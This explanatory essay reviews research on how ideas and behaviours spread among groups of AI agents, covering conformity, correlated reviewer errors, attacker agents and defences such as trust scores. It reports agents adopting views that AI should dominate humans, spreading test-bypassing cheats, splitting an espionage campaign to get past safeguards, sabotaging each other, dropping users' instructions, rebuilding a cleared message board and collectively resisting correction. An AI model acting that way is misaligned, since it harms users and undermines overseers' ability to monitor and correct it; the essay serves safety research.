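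Benign ideas, such as concern for whales, generally spread across the tested models. The view that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. More capable models weren't always more resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to ideas that called for an action rather than a view.

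The researchers also passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents, clearing each agent's conversation between meetings. If a share p of the agents that encounter an idea adopt it, the idea tends to spread when each adopter meets more than 1/p others. For example, if half adopt it, each adopter would need to meet more than two others.

In some chains, the message kept spreading while its content changed. A message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on ordinary hardware and Linux. Other messages merged with the agents' default instructions to be helpful. This resembles prior pull, since agents that reworded a message tended to make it more acceptable to themselves. A group can therefore agree on a message that no longer contains the original view.

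Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. A short general warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Agents with tasks of their own often forgot to pass the message on. In a simulated social network, the researchers' usual method failed to produce a message that kept spreading, and they found no highly successful example of such a message among real posts on Moltbook. However, they designed their messages using only a few models, so better-designed messages might spread further.

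The less alarming conclusion of Papadopoulos and colleagues is consistent with Vaid's results. A cheat helps an agent finish its existing task, while a new ideology competes with that task. The warnings also came at different times. Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents before they saw the message, and Vaid's warnings also worked well until the cheat had become accepted in the record.

Outside the laboratory, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it isn't yet clear how strong such influence is.

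### When a majority outweighs the model's preference

Cheating can spread from one agent, and a majority can keep a group holding a view that its members wouldn't otherwise choose. De Marzo and colleagues tested when this second effect happens, using nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026).

They ran groups of 50 agents, using much the same procedure as in the experiment with k and z. With Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 70% of agents started with the second, some groups moved towards the first and others towards the second. When 90% did, virtually all groups stayed with the second. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's groups chose renewable energy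 whatever the starting split.

In the study, a group counts as misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, whether or not the opinion it settles on is harmful. The opinion pairs include pizza and pasta, so a group could count as misaligned for choosing pasta, while a group that follows a harmful preference of its model counts as aligned.

A group can get stuck in this way if the majority force β is above 1 and the bias h is small enough:

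|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The limit rises from about 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so with stronger conformity, a group can stay stuck on the disfavoured opinion even when its agents' preference for the other is stronger. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. A group could get stuck on these pairs, but the percentages don't measure how often groups would. The researchers tested the formula on 20 pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered.

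To find the tipping points, they added stubborn agents. If there are z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, the lead m in the whole group settles where

m = (tanh[β(m + h)] + zs) / (1 + z)

with s equal to 1 or −1 depending on which side the stubborn agents support. Take 50 ordinary agents with β = 2 and a bias of 0.1 towards the first option. They keep to that option until z reaches about 0.28, so 15 stubborn agents on the other side are enough to tip them. If the stubborn agents then leave, about 97% of the group remains on the second option.

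The experiments showed the same lasting effect. Adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 permanently changed its position on gender and sex, but even 225 changed its position on renewable energy only until they left. In some cases, a share of stubborn agents below 10% was enough for a permanent change. If the agents had averaged their views, even one stubborn agent would eventually have brought the whole group to its position.

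The study's results for larger groups also complicate the earlier finding that conformity weakens as groups grow. In three models tested with 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink, which would make large groups easier to trap. But changing the wording of the prompt could move an opinion pair across the limit, and the agents never exchanged reasons. An agent that could argue for its view, or remember why it held it, might be less likely to change it.

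## When agreement among agents is a safety concern

Whether agreement among agents is safe depends on what they agree on, and on whether anyone would notice a bad agreement and could still correct it. A team of coding agents, for example, may settle on a convenient shared file format or on the harmful practice of bypassing tests. Any of five conditions makes a bad agreement less likely to be noticed and corrected, and an operator can test for each condition separately.

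### Nobody chose the behaviour

In the naming game, some groups settled on a word that their members liked less when tested alone. Something similar could happen with more important behaviour. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It is told to "get a good deal", but it also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Nobody has attached a score to either aim, so when many such agents deal with one another, we can't work out their eventual norms from payoffs. The firm could end up overpaying because that has become the agents' custom, even though nobody chose it.

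To check this condition, the operator has to write down the intended behaviour before the agents interact and then compare it with what the group does. Running the same agents in isolation shows whether interaction caused any difference.

Flint et al. measured a gap between what agents prefer individually and what the group settles on. This gap isn't necessarily harmful, and they stress in an article by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, that it isn't the same as a departure from human values. Operators therefore also have to ask whether they would have rejected the behaviour if someone had proposed it.

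### People or agents mistake agreement for evidence

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an agent judges such claims correctly 90% of the time. If the agent calls the claim true, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is. If three such agents reach that verdict independently, the odds are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if two of them only repeated the first, the odds are still 9 to 1. Someone who sees only the three matching answers can't tell whether the agents judged the claim independently.

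Anthropic tested whether agents give too much weight to a consensus. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents should have led the group to choose the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' errors came from the discussion rather than from an inability to weigh the facts.

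Because Anthropic designed these tasks so that the shared facts were misleading, the scores don't measure how often groups go wrong in ordinary work. An operator could check that using past questions on which the agents were unanimous and the right answer later became known. If unanimous groups were right no more often than single agents, their agreement added no information.

### Checks lose their independence

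Suppose five agents review every change to a program. Each misses 10% of faults, and a fault gets through if at least three of them miss it. If they err independently, the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or 0.86%. If the five are identical, they all miss the same faults, so 10% get through and four of the reviewers are useless. If they act as one half the time and independently the other half, the figure is halfway between, at 5.4%.

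| How the reviewers err | Two given reviewers both miss | Majority of five miss | All five miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1% | 0.86% | 0.001% | 41% |
| As one half the time | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% | 25% |
| Identically | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding reviewers hardly helps in the middle case. With 15 reviewers, a majority would still miss 5.0% of faults. Halving each reviewer's miss rate would help much more, since five reviewers would then miss about 2.6%.

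To test for this condition, an operator can plant known faults and record which ones each reviewer misses when working alone. The reviewers then check a similar set after reading one another's comments. If shared misses are common only in the second run, interaction causes them, and collecting votes before discussion would prevent them. If they are already common in the first run, as research on correlated errors suggests they often will be, keeping the reviewers apart won't help.

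Discussion can also improve a review. If one reviewer spots a fault and convinces the other four, all five agree and the fault doesn't get through. But it would be a mistake to count their final votes as five separate checks.

A reviewer can also fail by siding with the agent it reviews. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that many proposals for making advanced AI safe have one system check another, and that these proposals depend on the two systems having different objectives. They found very little research on how well such proposals withstand collusion.

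### The change outruns correction

If the number of agents that have picked up a behaviour doubles every minute, it grows from one to a million in about 20 minutes. Reaching ten million takes only about three minutes more, so a team that needs half an hour to notice and respond will be too late in either case. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps the attack needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

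Sometimes agents can pick up the behaviour from a shared source rather than from each other. Anderson points out that many agents may work in the same codebase or visit the same website. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it may affect all the others that read it, perhaps within minutes.

An operator can measure both speeds with a drill. They give one agent a harmless but recognisable habit, such as using an odd phrase in its comments, and time how long most of the group takes to adopt it. They also time how long the monitoring staff, who are not warned about the drill, take to notice the habit and stop it. The condition holds if the habit spreads to most of the group in less time than the staff take to stop it.

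### The change is hard to undo

In the earlier example with a majority force of 2, the 50 ordinary agents slightly preferred one option, but 15 stubborn agents tipped them to the other, and they stayed there after the 15 had left. By the same formula, six stubborn agents on the original side would be enough to bring the group back, because the members' own bias helps. If the bias favours the harmful option instead, six agents can tip the group into it and 15 are needed to get it out.

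De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group's majority opinion depends on its history. They started with 30 stubborn agents holding one opinion, gradually replaced them with 30 holding the other, and then reversed the process. With some opinion pairs, the group had opposite majorities on the way there and on the way back, even with the same number of stubborn agents on each side. An operator could run a simpler version by introducing a harmless change, removing its cause, and checking whether the group returns to its old behaviour.

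Clearing the agents' contexts may not stop the behaviour if shared files can bring it back. Even deleting those files may not work if the agents still have a reason to recreate them. Anderson reports that in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cleared the agents' original message board without having detected it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

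Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can together cause a disaster even when they are capable, have very similar goals, and each do what their own user wants. One of their experiments shows how small faults add up. They had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The loss per rewrite was only about 6%, which might well pass a test of a single rewrite.

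Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a real case in which a hacking group called GTG-1002 had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. This got past the safeguards. An agent that sees only its own small task may have no reason to refuse it.

Neither case involves agents that came to agree, but the same reasoning applies when agents do agree. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior author of the group-size study, says in Quadir's article that neither tests on single agents nor tests on groups of one size can establish that a group is safe. For example, De Marzo and colleagues' groups got stuck on opinions that their members disfavoured, and testing the members alone would not have revealed this, because each would have given its usual answer.

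Companies base some safety arguments on the finding that current models don't pursue a consistent hidden goal from one situation to the next. Anderson also argues that this finding wouldn't rule out a widespread failure if something in a shared environment can make many agents misbehave at once, since that wouldn't require such a goal.

This one clear example is enough to establish that safety can be lost when agents interact, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The Hugging Face attack is a poor guide to frequency because, as Anderson notes, OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for those evaluations and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

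### Why agreement is often useful

Agents that can't agree may do more damage than agents that agree too easily. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down the others' work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce that all three agents had accepted.

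In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the agents whose languages lost dropped their users' instructions. That was probably better than sabotage, but no user had chosen to settle the matter that way.

Good norms can spread in the same way as bad ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which 12 copies of a model repeatedly decided how much to give one another. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and often collapsed among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that developed enforcement norms just by talking, including punishment for agents that failed to punish rule-breakers.

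This side's best recent support comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found in August 2026 that benign ideas spread more readily than harmful ones and that a short warning stopped nearly all the spread. Exposure to a bad example also needn't lead to imitation, since Vaid's Claude Opus 5.5 agents reported the faulty test instead of copying a cheat. Anderson accepts that this kind of spread is currently easy to stop, but suggests that the experiments may have missed the kind of message that would arise and spread among real agents.

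These results are good evidence that bad behaviour doesn't generally prevail when agents interact, but they don't weaken the case for testing groups. In the giving experiment, cooperation rose with one model and fell with another, and a developer who had tested one agent at a time might not have known which to expect.

### Thinner networks

Cutting links between agents usually slows the spread of a behaviour, which gives the operator more time. But if the model's own leaning determines where the group ends up, cutting links won't necessarily change the outcome.

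The position of the remaining links can matter more than their number. Abedini and colleagues had groups of six agents answer multiple-choice questions over ten rounds. One agent was an attacker told to keep defending a wrong answer. For questions that the group got right without an attacker, they counted how many of the honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

The attacker misled 33% of the agents when every agent could hear every other, which takes 15 links. A star network has only five links, because one central agent exchanges messages with all the rest. In the star, the attacker misled 24% of the agents from an outer position but 65% from the centre. Many working systems are stars, because one agent hands out the tasks.

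The Friedkin-Johnsen model explains the ranking. Let ψ be the share of an honest agent's settled opinion that comes from what it hears rather than from its own starting view. If the attacker never moves and holds the centre of a star of N agents, its share of the group's final average opinion is

1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

With six agents and ψ = 0.8, that is 83%. If each honest agent that hears the attacker gives it a fifth of its attention, the corresponding formulas give 54% when everyone hears everyone and 40% for an attacker at the edge of a star. Adding honest agents to bring the total to 50, with attention spread evenly, cuts the attacker's share to 9% in the fully connected group but only to 80% when the attacker is at the centre of a star.

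Other evidence on thin networks is mixed. Papadopoulos and colleagues refined harmful messages in a fully connected group, but the messages did worse in a more divided one because they often failed at the second step. On the other hand, *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a 1993 theorem by the economist Glenn Ellison. It shows that when players deal only with their neighbours, a strategy that is safer for each player but worse for everyone can take over quickly.

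Removing links between agents also reduces how much they help each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), removing a shared channel cut the rate of favours between agents from 86% to 20%. Some of those favours bypassed the intended procedure, so an operator might welcome part of the drop. Agents may also restore links the designer removed. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that in many of 2026's cybersecurity incidents, agents made contact through channels nobody had approved.

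### Deliberate diversity

Hammond and colleagues recommend using a variety of models, watching for correlated behaviour, and releasing updates gradually so that a fault doesn't reach every agent at once. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go much further in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), arguing that perfect alignment is impossible, so developers should maintain a mix of competing agents with partly different goals, in which none can dominate.

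They argue that the chance of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. That follows if the agents fail independently. Five independent agents that each turn harmful 10% of the time would all do so at once 0.001% of the time. But if all five behave identically half the time and independently otherwise, the figure is 5%, as in the table of reviewers. Giving the agents different goals doesn't guarantee independence, especially if the models learned from much the same text.

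Diversity also makes it more likely that at least one agent turns harmful. The chance is 10% with five identical agents and 41% with five independent ones (last column of the table). This increase may be acceptable if the other agents can stop a harmful one, but if one agent can do the damage alone, for instance by leaking a password, diversity makes the damage more likely.

The impossibility proof is also of limited use. It rests on the halting problem: Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Similarly, no procedure can decide for every possible agent whether its behaviour will settle down, but we may still be able to prove useful things about a particular agent.

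Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea with debates on topics such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth. A person tried to provoke a group of well-known chatbots, and two models told to be subversive did the same in a group of smaller open models. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters of views, while the chatbots' comments formed about five at most. The open models also changed their opinions more often, and some frequently agreed with the subversive models.

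The researchers take this variety as support for their proposal, but the open group had more members and two provocateurs instead of one, and either difference could have increased the number of views. The experiment also didn't test whether diverse agents would stop a harmful one. The open models' readiness to change their views could even be a weakness, since a harmful agent might persuade them.

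### Weighting neighbours by trust

Abedini and colleagues also tried giving unreliable agents less influence. The agents first answered ten practice questions with known answers. The system then labelled each agent's messages with a trust score based on that agent's accuracy, and told the others to follow the trusted agents rather than the majority.

The trust scores worked well against an attacker that was wrong from the start. But an attacker that answered the practice questions correctly before misleading the group did far more damage than it could have without the scores. The researchers therefore added a version that kept updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. The table shows how many of the initially correct agents the attacker misled.

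| Model | No trust scores | Practice scores, simple attacker | Practice scores, patient attacker | Updated scores, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Even with updated scores, three of the five models did worse against the patient attacker than with no trust scores. So this defence could backfire in an open system, where an attacker can build a good reputation first. The operator also needs a steady supply of questions with known answers, and these are hardest to provide for difficult judgements, where independent opinions are most valuable.

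Making agents more sceptical in general isn't a good substitute. Anthropic notes that scepticism helps against a source that lies but hurts when one agent has a fact the others lack. Trust scores could cause the same problem if the agent with that fact has a poor record on other questions.

### Testing groups of several sizes

Testing a range of group sizes, as Baronchelli recommends, can reveal problems that appear only above a certain size, like the reversal in the Llama groups, though testing doesn't make a group safer by itself. Running every size with real agents would be expensive. It would be cheaper to start by simulating large groups from single agents' responses, as Flint et al. did, and check a few sizes with real agents.

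The tests should also vary how much each agent writes. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than its share can have the effect of a majority. They add that someone could mislead a single agent by showing it invented peers who all hold the same view. An agent that passes every test alone may therefore need another test with invented peers.

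### Agents that hold to a rule

The most direct remedy is to make agents harder to persuade. When Abedini and colleagues prompted the honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive, the attacker generally did worse, although the prompt helped Ministral only a little. In the star example, lowering ψ from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the central attacker's share from 83% to 50%.

But the formula gives the same result if the agent at the centre is right and everyone else is wrong, so an honest coordinator trying to correct the group would lose just as much influence. Stubborn agents can also block a useful agreement, as committed agents did in Dhayalkar's simulations, and a stubborn agent that is bad at the task gains influence it shouldn't have.

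The same trade-off could affect human control. Anderson warns that training agents to resist manipulation by other agents may make them more attached to their current goals and less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct them or shut them down. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues similarly argue that the safeguards that help commercial models resist provocation could make a misaligned model harder to steer back.

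A narrow rule should have fewer drawbacks than general stubbornness. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, limits on what a helping agent may do worked better than rules about whom the others should ask. An agent could likewise refuse to bypass tests no matter which agent suggests it, remain open to persuasion about everything else, and accept corrections through a channel only its operator can use. This arrangement protects human control only while other agents can't access the channel. Even then, it may not be enough for a group, since Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that each accept correction can still resist it collectively.
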